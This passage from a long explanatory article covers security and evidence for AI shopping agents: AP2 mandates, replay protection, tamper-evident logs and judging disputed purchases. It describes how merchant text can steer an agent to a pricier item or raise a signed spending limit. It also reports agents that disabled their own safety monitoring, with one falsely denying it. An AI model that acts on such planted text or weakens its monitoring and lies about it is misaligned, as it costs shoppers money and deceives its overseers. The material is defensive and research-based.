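- **Payment lookups.** The agent can no longer name the customer whose payment methods it wants. The wallet works this out from the login session, so the agent can't ask for anyone else's.
- **Changed orders.** Software saves the listing when the agent displays it, then compares it with the signed order. Every item must be one that the listing showed, at the price it showed, and the total must add up. The quantity can't exceed the request, and the money must go to the merchant that displayed the product.
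- **Steered choices.** If the request has no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match, the user has to confirm the choice.

In the tests, the checks on lookups and orders blocked the attacks they were designed for and rejected no legitimate purchases. The checks depend on an accurate copy of the listing, so ordinary code, not the model, should save that copy.

A-VIP cannot block a steered choice. The order check rejected none of the 68 orders that resulted from false statements, because each was for a real product at its listed price and so contained no discrepancy. A shopper who wanted the $95 kettle would have signed the same order as the shopper whose agent was misinformed.

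The confirmation rule flagged all 68, because the promoted product always cost more. But the shopper still has to make the right decision. If the agent has just told them that the $60 kettle is out of production, a warning that the promoted one costs $35 more may not change their mind.

The rule can also annoy shoppers with unnecessary questions. On 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was the right answer, it asked for confirmation on all 16 without a budget and none of the 8 with one. Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the extra questions without weakening the protection. This seems too optimistic, because the rule treats a budget as approval of any price within it, so the shopper with a $100 limit would get no warning about the $95 kettle. The rule also misses a seller who promotes a product at the same price as the cheapest match.

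### Do constraints limit the damage?

AP2's developers don't expect to stop prompt injection, so they rely on the person's constraints to keep the worst case "strictly bounded" even if a model makes a poor choice.

Constraints on payee and price work well against some attacks. One of AP2's two sample shopping agents, which buys things while the person is away, sets a list of allowed payees and a price range. Louck and colleagues applied both constraints to the results of attacks on 27 models. The payee list stopped all 634 attempts to redirect the money, and a price ceiling equal to the listed price stopped all 534 inflated prices. But all 597 orders with an extra item got through because the total hadn't changed. AP2's separate constraint on items should catch those, if the mandate includes it.

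The other sample agent, for purchases that the person confirms at checkout, sets no constraints. AP2's software finds no violations in an empty list, so any purchase passes this check. A reasonable defense of this design is that the person reviews the exact order, and a careful person would probably notice an extra item or a wrong price. In the kettle case, though, the screen shows a real product at its real price, and there is no reason for it to show the cheaper one.

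Constraints also limit the loss on each purchase, but a seller can still gain a lot by misleading many agents. The shopper with a $100 limit loses at most $35 by buying the wrong kettle. A seller who misleads 10,000 agents in the same way takes in an extra $350,000 without exceeding anyone's limit.

The payment lookup happens before any mandate exists, so no constraint applies to it. The researchers reported this flaw to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and began work on a fix. They disclosed the false-statement attacks separately, and those were still under review when they wrote the paper.

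A merchant may even be able to influence the constraints. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analyzed version 0.2 of AP2 in August and demonstrated an attack on someone who asks for a camera costing at most $50:

1. The agent provider uses a second agent to compare each draft mandate with the user's request. An update loosens its instructions, so it now accepts differences that the context seems to justify.
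2. The merchant's catalog includes a claim that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80.
3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the draft, which now has an $80 ceiling and no limit on who can receive the money.
4. The second agent raises no alarm. The approval screen describes a camera that should cost $50, with the rest as headroom, and the user approves.
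5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

The payment is within the signed limit, so checking the constraints doesn't block it. The remedy is to stop a merchant's text from raising a limit. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact limit, state that the payee is unrestricted, and reject any limit above the one the user gave.

Their full catalog has 48 threats, eight of which they rate as high risk in at least one type of deployment. Eight outside raters scored a sample of the threats and reached the same severity level 92.5% of the time. This suggests that the scoring method is consistent, but not that the attacks are common. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time, so they built their own system to attack.

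### Using one approval twice

A person can also get an unwanted purchase when someone uses a genuine approval twice, which security researchers call a replay. An agent might order a kettle, lose its connection before the reply arrives and send the order again. A thief might also copy the mandate from a debugging log and resubmit it. In both cases, the second order has the same valid signature as the first.

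The usual way to stop a mandate from being used twice is to give each one a different nonce, a value that works only once. When a mandate arrives, the checking software looks up its nonce in a list of those already used. If the nonce is there, the software rejects the mandate. Otherwise, it adds the nonce to the list and continues. As with a shared spending counter, the software must check the list and add the nonce in a single step. It can delete a nonce once the mandate has expired, which keeps the list short.

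A nonce doesn't stop a thief who takes an unused mandate to a different store. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check. The signed mandate includes a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted scope. The software computes the same hash from the actual request and rejects the request if the two differ.

The researchers, who work at eBay, simulated both kinds of misuse. A system that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks, while one with the nonce and the hash stopped them all. That perfect score isn't surprising, since the simulation included only attacks that the checks were designed to stop. The simulation also showed that the checks add little delay, about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

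Version 0.2 of AP2 added defenses against replay, and its sample closed mandates contain a nonce and name the intended recipient. Open mandates are harder to protect because an agent could sign several closed mandates under the same open one, each with a new nonce. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has received a rejection of the earlier attempt, but a hijacked agent might ignore the rule. Payment companies can reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. To guard against such reuse, one of them needs to count how often the agent has used the open mandate.

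A nonce can also tie a payment to a particular order. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines payments in stablecoins, which are digital currencies that usually track the dollar. The software that moves the money checks only the fields that the person's wallet signed, which may leave out much of the mandate. In a common setup the nonce is random, so a payment for one $95 order could pass as payment for a different $95 order. In tests on local copies of the deployed software, this substitution worked in all 300 trials with a random nonce and in none of the 300 where the nonce was a hash of the order's terms.

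You et al. deliberately leave out steering before the signature. If the agent has chosen the wrong kettle, the improved nonce will tie the payment to the order for that kettle.

### What the signature is evidence of

AP2's signed fields show what the user approved, but not the other products on offer or what the agent told the user. AP2's documentation is therefore too broad in claiming that mandates and receipts that have passed the checks for a dispute can serve as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw. *Get In, Decide, Prove (2026)*, a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, gives a more accurate description: mandates are strong evidence for the signed facts, but don't show that the signed cart matched the person's request.

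In the kettle case, the signature is strong evidence that the shopper approved one kettle at $95 from this seller, so it would defeat a claim that the price was really $60. It has no bearing on the shopper's actual complaint that they approved the order only because their agent gave them false information. If the shopper had been away, their signature would show only that they approved the limits, because the agent would have picked the kettle.

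To make the steering visible later, the record needs several things that a mandate leaves out:

- the shopper's original request
- the product pages as the agent received them, including those for products it rejected, with the address and time of each
- the agent's messages to the shopper before the approval
- the exact version of the model and the provider's instructions to it

Saving a link to each page isn't enough, because the seller can delete the false sentence after the sale or show agents text that human visitors never see. Aviv and colleagues recommend tying the material that shaped a purchase to the signed mandate. One way is to include a hash of the saved pages, so that the provider can't later substitute different ones. It would be better still if sellers signed their product descriptions. AP2 requires the merchant to sign the final order but not the text that led the agent to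 it, so a seller could deny having written the false sentence.

An investigator who finds the sentence still has to show that it was false and that it affected the choice. The marketplace's stock records could show that the $60 kettle was available that day. To test the effect, the investigator could give the same model the same request and pages many times, with and without the sentence. If the agent picks the $95 kettle in nearly every run with the sentence and almost never without it, the sentence probably caused the purchase. The provider has to keep the old model available for this test, since a newer one might react differently.

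Saving everything an agent reads would take a lot of storage and reveal a lot about the shopper. A provider could reduce both problems by keeping only the pages for products that the agent seriously compared, and deleting them once the dispute period ends. But ordinary software should select the pages, because a model misled by a false statement may also leave out the page that contains it.

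## Keeping logs that expose alteration and omission

Most of the records that could settle a dispute, such as mandates, status checks and saved product pages, end up in the agent provider's log. The provider may also be the company that those records would embarrass. Suppose its log of the shirt purchase has four entries:

1. At 2:00 pm, the shopper writes, "Find me a shirt under $30. Don't buy it."
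2. At 2:03, the agent opens the store's page.
3. At 2:04, the agent orders a shirt.
4. At 2:05, the agent tells the shopper about the order.

If someone at the provider deletes "Don't buy it" from the log, the log becomes evidence for the provider instead of the shopper. An administrator of an ordinary database can do this with one command and leave no trace in the entry. Passwords and backups make the change harder, but the provider controls those too.

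### Signed entries and hash chains

If the provider's software signs each entry as it writes it, a hacker without the private key can't reword an entry undetected. The hacker can still delete an entry, because the other signatures stay valid. Numbering the entries exposes a deletion from the middle of the log but not from the end. If a log has four entries and the hacker deletes the fourth, it looks like a log that stopped at the third. Signatures also don't prevent the provider from changing the log, because the provider has the key and can sign a new version of any entry.

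A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on everything before it. If e₁ to e₄ are the entries and H is the hash function, the software computes:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃), h₄ = H(h₃, e₄)

Rewording e₁ changes h₁, which changes h₂, and so on up to h₄. Anyone who saved h₄ that afternoon can recompute the chain and find that the result no longer matches the saved value. But if nobody outside the provider saved h₄, the provider can reword e₁ and recompute the rest, which takes a laptop a few seconds for a million short entries.

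*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to stop an intruder from changing earlier log entries undetected. The details are in an earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine starts with a secret key and uses it to compute a check value for the first entry. It then replaces the key with the key's hash, erases the old key, and repeats this after every entry. An intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101, but can't reverse the hash to get the earlier keys. A separate trusted machine has the starting key, so it can compute all the others and check the whole log.

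The method also exposes the removal of entries from the end of a log. When the software finishes a log, it writes a closing entry and erases the last key. An intruder can't cut the log short and add a false closing entry, because forging that entry would require a key that no longer exists on the machine.

The design does not protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. Kelsey repeated the warning years later in an email quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), saying that such logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them. A dishonest provider could defeat the log's protection by keeping the keys it is supposed to erase.

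### Merkle trees

Hash chains are also slow to check, because a checker may have to process a large part of the log, including other customers' entries, to confirm that one entry belongs to the chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that proving one randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, while the paper's own design needed 3 kilobytes.

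The log uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose a log has eight entries and a shopper wants to confirm that entry 3 is among them. The provider supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The shopper's software hashes entry 3, then combines the result with the three supplied hashes, one at a time, in that order. If the final result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log.

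Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a proof for a log of 10,000 entries needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same size for a log of agent actions. A proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The shopper sees only hashes of other people's entries.

A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without any change to its earlier entries. Suppose the shopper saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The provider supplies the hash for the group 5–8, and the shopper's software combines it with the old root, which should produce the new root. If someone has reworded entry 1 since then, the left half of the new tree has a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a value for 5–8 that makes the result match. Logs of less convenient sizes need a few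 more hashes, but the principle is the same.

A Merkle tree reduces the work of checking a log, but Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering if nobody examines the log. The provider can also build a new tree from rewritten entries as easily as it can recompute a chain, so the tree protects the log only if someone else has an old root.

### Witnesses and timestamps

A checkpoint is a signed summary of a log at one moment that others keep so they can detect later rewriting. It contains the number of entries, the root, and often the time. A witness is an outside organization that saves checkpoints. When the provider submits a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a proof that it is consistent with the last one it saved, and adds its own signature only if the proof succeeds. The witness doesn't need to see the entries.

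The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency. Browsers check that a website is genuine using a certificate issued by a certificate authority. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept traffic from users in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates, built as Merkle trees. Major browsers now reject new certificates without evidence of logging, and a company can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in its name.

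In Google's explanation of such logs, every user's software should check quick proofs, while a few specialists download all the data for full audits. A log of people's purchases can't be opened to specialists in this way, but its checkpoints can be public because the root in each checkpoint reveals nothing about the entries.

Trusted timestamps add evidence of when a record existed. The provider sends a hash of the record to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs both. The service never receives the record itself. A timestamp of 2:10 pm shows that the record existed by 2:10, though it could be older. To establish the earliest time the record could have been created, the software can include something in it that nobody could have predicted, such as a checkpoint that a public log released at 2:00. The software must then have created the record between 2:00 and 2:10.

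In June 2026, the IETF standardized a portable form of these proofs in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), which defines receipts that can accompany a document. A store that gets a grant with an inclusion receipt can check the receipt without contacting the log. The store's software computes the root from the grant and the hashes in the receipt, then checks the log's signature on that root. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published the same month, describes the wider system.

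Other parts were unfinished in late November, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page. The document on how software should talk to such a log was with the editors, and a further receipt format was due to go before the IETF's steering group on December 17. The page also lists 39 related documents, about 15 of which have "agent" in the title. These are individual proposals, and one, on agent payments, has been discontinued by its author. There is therefore no standard for what an entry about an agent's action should contain, although there is a standard way to prove that a log contains an entry.

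### Early rewrites, split views and backdating

A provider can still rewrite its log before anyone else has a checkpoint. If it sends checkpoints to a witness every hour, and the shopper complains at 2:30 about the order at 2:04, the provider has until 3:00 to reword the instruction and rebuild the tree. The 3:00 checkpoint will then match the false version. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window. Sending the shopper's app a signed receipt for the instruction before the agent starts work would be better, because the shopper then has evidence that the provider can't change.

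The same risk exists when the user runs the agent. Zhang built a Merkle log that prevents agents on personal computers from altering their history, but acknowledges that a user who fully controls the computer can change the stored data and rebuild the tree. A shopper who regrets a purchase could add "Don't buy it" to their own log, so a store would need an outside checkpoint as much as a shopper does.

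A provider can also keep two logs, showing the shopper one that includes "Don't buy it" and the store one that doesn't. Each log has valid signatures and passes every consistency proof against its own earlier checkpoints, so someone has to compare checkpoints from the two logs to detect the fraud. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots are strong evidence against the provider, because a single append-only log has only one root for a given number of entries.

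Crosby and Wallach propose that clients pass checkpoints to auditors, who compare them, or that the log publish each checkpoint where everyone sees the same one. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes a way for services that don't trust one another to link their histories, so that one service's past becomes part of another's record.

Witnesses can make the comparison automatic. Suppose there are five, and software accepts a checkpoint only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Requiring four signatures would raise that minimum to three witnesses, but the log couldn't issue an accepted checkpoint while two witnesses were offline.

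Someone who steals a signing key can backdate grants. For example, a thief who takes a shopper's key in December can sign a grant and date it October 3. The signature will be valid, and nothing in the grant will show that the date is false. Relying parties can guard against this by refusing any grant that lacks an outside timestamp or a log receipt from its claimed date. The public log in Nelson's Delegation Receipts serves this purpose.

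An outside timestamp doesn't help with grants that the thief signs and timestamps before anyone notices the theft, but it does limit disputes to the time between the theft and its discovery. A shopper who reports a stolen key on December 10 can dispute a grant from December 8 but will struggle to disown one timestamped in October. A thief could also steal the timestamping service's key, which is a reason to use two services for large transactions.

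### Why a perfect log can't prove that nothing is missing

None of these tools can expose an event that the log never recorded, such as the extra email that the firm's mail gateway caught. That email comes from a longer case in which Zhao and colleagues work out what evidence can and cannot show.

The firm says that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. That is too vague to check, so the case replaces it with the narrower claim that every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash. One approval can cover several documents for the same recipient.

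An auditor checks the claim against the agent's log, the grants on the firm's authorization server and the deliveries on its mail gateway. The auditor finds the claim contradicted if these records establish even one violation, and supported if the evidence shows that they captured every relevant email and that each email complied. Otherwise, the auditor finds the claim undecidable and names the missing record.

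The case goes through five states of the evidence:

| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Only the agent's settings | Undecidable | The settings let the agent email any address, but don't show what it sent |
| B. Three matching records of one email | This email complied | The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient at 10:02:15 |
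| C. An email to a press address, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant | The claim is contradicted | The server's log is complete and has no grant for it |
| D. An email with no grant in the agent's log, from an hour for which the firm has lost the server's log | Undecidable for this email | A grant may have existed |
| E. Four emails at the gateway, but three in the agent's signed log | Undecidable for the fourth email | A person may have sent it from the same account |

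In state C, the user may have wanted to send the email, but only the agent's own interface recorded the approval. In state D, the firm's only mistake may have been losing a file, so reporting a violation would confuse a missing record with a missing approval.

State B settles one email but doesn't support the claim about March. To prove that claim, the auditor would need to match every other delivery too, though a single bad email can disprove it.

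Zhao and colleagues then prove that a log written only by the company under audit can never support such a claim. In one possible history of a month, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another possible history of the same month, it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and leaves *c* out of the log, so the log is identical in both histories.

An auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if *c* happened and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the auditor can only answer "undecidable". The same argument works for a log of any length, because the agent could always have sent one more unauthorized email without recording it. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, since they cover only the entries that the company submitted.

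The proof assumes the company may omit actions but never invents them. Real companies can do both, which gives the auditor even less reason to rely on the log. But the proof concerns certainty, while a civil court asks only what is more likely than not. A judge might reasonably accept a provider's log if months of its entries had matched the bank's records and nobody had found a gap. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real agent.

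Even so, the argument is useful to buyers of agent software. When a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", buyers can ask who else keeps a record of the same events.

### An outside record of what an agent did

Investigators need a record kept outside the agent's control, because the agent's own account may be false. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases don't show how often agents give false accounts. But this agent had disabled part of the system meant to monitor it, so an investigator who relied on its answer would also have been misled about how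 complete the evidence was.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether an outside record can expose a coding agent's false log. An agent's harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it messages, runs the tools it asks for and writes the log. In 28 runs of a coding agent called aider, they made the harness write a false log. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.

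The harness also kept a hash chain over its log. As expected, the chain was valid in all 28 runs and caught none of the false records, because the harness wrote them during the run and never changed them afterwards. A record kept outside the harness exposed the false records in all 28 runs.

The outside record covered two things the harness couldn't avoid: its messages to and from the model, and the programs and files it used on the computer. Software compared this record with the harness's log. Anything found only in the outside record was an omission from the log, and anything found only in the log was an invention.

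In a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before they collected any logs, then applied them to 84 new runs with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of the 66 changes they had made to copies of the logs and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. It also found real gaps in 15 originals that looked complete and that nobody had tampered with. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool request at a time. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection.

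Careful reading would not have found most of the changes. In a separate test of 115 altered logs, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

Checking a log against only one outside record can also miss a false entry. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a passed one before showing the result to the model, so the record of messages to the model contained the same false result as the log. The computer had separately recorded the failure reported by the test program, and this record exposed the change in all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide. Similarly, a provider's software could report to a shopping agent's model that a payment had been declined when it had gone through.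 The messages to the model would match the provider's log, and only the bank's records would show the payment.

These results come from five harnesses on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method would work for an agent that shops for weeks. The researchers also had to adjust the rules for each log format. In an earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Adding exemptions for harmless differences reduced that number to one.

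The bigger obstacle is deciding who should run the outside record. The experiments assumed an honest operator, but a shopping agent's provider would probably run both the agent and the computer it works on. Dai and colleagues suggest also checking the record against copies held by the company that supplies the model. They retrieved one such company's copies of 708 exchanges, and all of them matched the outside record exactly. This check only works when different companies build the agent and supply the model, which rules out an agent like OpenAI's Dots, where the same company has both copies.

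### Who could keep the second record

Some companies already record agents' actions for their own purposes. The table compares four of them.

| Who keeps the record | What it can show | What it misses | What it reveals about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | The recipient, time and attachments of each email | Emails sent through another service | Whom they write to, and perhaps what about |
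| Authorization server | Grants, limits and withdrawals | Actions in a logged-in browser session that never use a token | Which services they connect |
| Merchant | The items, price and delivery address | The instruction, and purchases elsewhere | What they buy from that store |
| Bank | Every payment from the account | The items, free sign-ups and payments from other accounts | Where they spend money, and how much |

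A bank's record is the best check for missing purchases because it covers every store. If the agent's log lists 11 payments in a month and the bank's statement lists 12, one is missing from the log. If the log lists 12 and the statement lists 11, the agent may have logged a failed payment, used another card or invented a payment. Card payments can take a few days to appear on the statement, so software that compares the two should wait before reporting a gap. It should run the comparison about once a week rather than after a complaint, while other records still exist and people remember what they asked for.

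None of these companies is fully independent. A merchant wants to keep the sale, and a bank may have to refund a payment the customer didn't authorize. In the email case, the mail gateway and the agent belong to the same firm. Different teams run them, but a manager could order both teams to change their records. Still, each company's interests make some false records less likely than others. A store might exaggerate what a shopper agreed to, but it has little reason to hide an order it wants to be paid for.

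The most important gap in the shirt dispute is the instruction "Don't buy it", which none of the four would normally see. The shopper's phone could keep that second record by saving the conversation and exchanging signed hashes of it with the provider before the agent starts work, much as two people each keep a signed copy of a contract.

A second record can also leak private information. Zhao and colleagues recommend including only the fields needed to check the claim, and limiting who can read the record and how long it is kept. For example, a mail gateway can check P-7 using the recipient, the time, an identifier and a hash of the attachment, without keeping the text of the email. But even the recipient's address can reveal sensitive information if it belongs to a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer.

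A log that exposes deletions can still allow old entries to be removed. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the log's operator can remove them under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. For example, a provider could promise to delete ordinary purchases after two years, and an auditor could confirm that it hadn't also deleted a disputed one from last month.

Certificate Transparency suggests another way to deal with omission, by making unlogged actions fail. Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. A store could similarly refuse any grant that arrives without a log receipt, so a provider couldn't use a grant it had left out of the log. As with mandates, this works only at stores that require the receipt.

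### Keeping signatures provable for years

A dispute can start long after a purchase. In the United States, a buyer or seller of goods generally has four years to sue for breach of contract, and an agent's authority to manage investments could matter for decades. A signature is good evidence only if nobody else could have made it. If someone later finds a way to forge that kind of signature, a court can't tell whether a grant dated 2026 is genuine or was forged in 2030.

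This became a more pressing concern on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

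A company that keeps signed grants therefore can't tell whether its own signatures are among those affected, but it can still protect them by renewing their timestamps. Suppose a shopper signs a grant in 2026 with an older algorithm, and the provider gets it timestamped with the same algorithm. In 2027, the provider gets a second timestamp that uses a post-quantum algorithm and covers the grant, its signature and the first timestamp. If someone breaks the older algorithm in 2029, the second timestamp still shows that the signature existed in 2027, before anyone could forge it.

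The provider has to add the new timestamp before anyone can forge the old signatures, because a later one would protect forged signatures as well as genuine ones. Waiting for the companies to publish the details would be risky. Renewal also takes little work, since one timestamp on the root of a Merkle tree can cover a million grants.

A weakness in the hash function would require more work, because the old tree's hashes could no longer be trusted to identify the documents. The provider would have to hash every document again with a stronger function, build a new tree and get a timestamp for its root. This works only if someone has kept the documents themselves. Evidence Record Syntax, an IETF standard from 2007, describes both kinds of renewal.

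Software should also make algorithms easy to replace. Each record needs a label for the algorithm it uses, and the signature should cover that label so that nobody can change it. The IETF's receipts standard, by Steele and colleagues, works this way, but so far it defines only one kind of tree, which uses SHA-256. A tree with another hash function needs a separate registration, so companies can't assume that software for one kind will read the other.

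Supporting old algorithms indefinitely creates its own risk, because a forger can choose the weakest one that the software still accepts. Software should therefore have a cutoff date for each algorithm. After that date, it could accept a signature made with the algorithm only if a trustworthy timestamp shows that the signature existed before the cutoff.

New grants can use post-quantum signatures from the start, but these are larger. Many current signatures are 64 bytes long, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. A million grants would need about 2.4 gigabytes for signatures instead of 64 megabytes. A provider can handle that, but it could slow down a small device. During the transition, a signer can use an old and a new algorithm together and require both signatures to be valid, so that a forger would have to break both.

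If a shopper's phone can't produce post-quantum signatures yet, the provider can still put one on each checkpoint and renew the timestamps on the shopper's older signatures. This is worth doing for a grant that lets an agent manage someone's pension, but it may not be for a $30 shirt, because the refund period will end long before anyone breaks the signature.

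## Judging a disputed action from the records

When someone disputes an agent's action, a bank employee, an arbitrator or a judge has to decide what happened from the surviving records. An investigator who starts with the most impressive record may use it to answer a different question from the one in dispute.

### Setting the question and the rule

The shirt dispute raises two separate questions: whether the shopper authorized this agent to order this shirt at 2:04 pm, and who should pay if they didn't. Asking whether the purchase was "legitimate" is too vague to investigate because it mixes the two. Even if the shopper didn't authorize the order, the store may still keep the money if apparent authority protects it.

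Before reading any records, the investigator should also write down who has to prove authority, how convincing the proof must be, and what follows if a record is missing. Otherwise, after seeing a valid login, the investigator will be tempted to decide that it is enough. For a cheap shirt that the shopper can return, a reasonable rule is that the store must show, with any persuasive evidence, that the shopper probably authorized the purchase.

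It also helps to list in advance the records that should exist if everything went properly, because a gap is then much easier to notice. For a purchase, these records are the conversation, the grant, the approval screen, the order, the charge and the delivery.

### Collecting the records and checking them

The investigator should get each record from the company that wrote it. A screenshot of the store's order in the provider's file shows only what the provider chose to copy. If two companies hold the same document, the investigator should ask both for it.

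Under AP2, the shopping agent and the merchant may each be able to supply the Checkout Mandate, and the agent, the wallet, the card network or the payment processor may be able to supply the Payment Mandate. The copies can legitimately differ, because the agent shows each company only the limits that company needs to check. The merchant's copy is therefore the best evidence of what the merchant could see, and the agent's full copy is the best evidence of everything the person approved.

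Next come the signatures and hashes. AP2 sets out these checks for a dispute:

1. Repeat the merchant's original checks on the Checkout Mandate, including every limit in it.
2. Compute the hash of the merchant's signed order again, instead of trusting the stored one.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt contains the hash of this Checkout Mandate.
4. Check that the Payment Mandate is for the same order.
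5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt contains the hash of this Payment Mandate.

A mandate shows only that someone gave permission. The merchant and the payment processor must each return a signed receipt showing whether they accepted or rejected it. Suppose a shopper buys a shirt and a jacket on the same day, and the store answers a complaint about the jacket with the shirt's mandate and the jacket's receipt. Both documents are genuine, but the third check fails because the receipt contains the hash of the jacket's mandate.

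A record can fail a check without fraud, for example because someone sent the wrong version of a file or lost the random values needed to read a hidden limit. The investigator should set the record aside as unproven and ask for another copy.

AP2 doesn't specify who decides a dispute, how long anyone must keep the mandates or how an investigator can get them. A store could delete its mandates after a month and still comply. A bank may have the Payment Mandate but not the Checkout Mandate, which lists the goods. AP2's developers suggest that companies could request the missing mandate automatically, using the transaction identifier in the Payment Mandate, but they haven't yet defined how.

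### From a valid record to a finding

The investigator then checks whether the mandate was valid when the agent acted, at 2:04 pm that day. It may have expired since, because a mandate that lasts an hour will run out long before anyone complains. If the person withdrew it, the investigator also needs to know when the store could have found out.

The action is within the grant only if it satisfies every limit, so it helps to write each limit beside the matching fact: the item, quantity, total price, seller, time and number of earlier uses.

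Some purchases satisfy every written limit and are still useless. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as the traveler specified, but with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveler could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. An investigator should record one finding on the written limits, which a computer can make, and another on what a reasonable person would have understood from the request, which needs human judgment.

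To find missing events, the investigator uses the list made at the start. If the bank's records show a charge that isn't in the agent's log, the investigator should trust the rest of the log less. A missing conversation is harder to spot because no other company would normally have a copy. The provider should explain why it is missing, since it had the conversation and could have kept it.

As in Zhao and colleagues' audits, there are three possible findings: "authorized", "not authorized" and "cannot be determined". A finding of "cannot be determined" should name the missing record. Somebody still has to pay for the shirt in that case, and the burden of proof determines who. If the store loses because nobody kept the instruction, the written decision should say so, rather than imply that the shopper told the agent not to buy.

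### The shirt dispute with four sets of evidence

If the only evidence is each company's own logs, showing the provider's instruction, the store's order and the payment service's charge, the finding is "cannot be determined". The shopper or someone else in the household might have ordered the shirt by hand.

This could change if the provider's log shows that its agent placed an order at 2:04, and the store's order has the same time, item and price. The agent then very probably bought the shirt. The instruction is also fairly believable, because the provider produced it against its own interest. If the shopper had later changed their mind, the provider would have every reason to produce the message saying so. The finding is then "not authorized". Luitel's proposal in Fortune for a shared task reference would replace this inference from matching times with a direct link between the two records.

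Suppose the store has only the order and the standing access token that came with it, and that the token is based on an approval the shopper gave in October. These records make it likely that the order came through the provider's app. They don't show what the shopper wanted when the order was placed, so the finding on authority is still "cannot be determined".

If the provider then produces the instruction, the finding changes to "not authorized", but apparent authority may still protect the store. The shopper may have a better claim against the provider than against the store.

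If a shopper asked only for a search, there should be no signed mandate to buy. If the store requires a signed mandate with constraints and can't produce one, the finding is "not authorized".

Suppose instead that the agent misunderstood and drafted mandates for one shirt at up to $30, and the shopper approved them without reading them. The shopper now says they asked only for a search, but nobody kept the conversation. If the shopper's own key signed the mandates and all five checks succeed, the finding is "authorized", because the shopper's memory is weak evidence against a specific signed approval.

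The result is less certain if the provider's key, rather than the shopper's, signed the records. AP2 lets a store accept the provider's signature if the provider is on a list of trusted companies. If the shopper denies seeing any approval screen, the finding should be "cannot be determined" until the provider explains how its screen works and why only the shopper could have approved the purchase.

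**A mandate and an independent record.** Now suppose the shopper's phone also saved the conversation and exchanged signed hashes with the provider as each message arrived. There are at least three possibilities:

- The conversation contains "Don't buy it" and no later change. The shopper approved the mandates by mistake, after the agent turned a search into a purchase. The store relied on a valid grant and can keep the sale, but the provider should repay the shopper.
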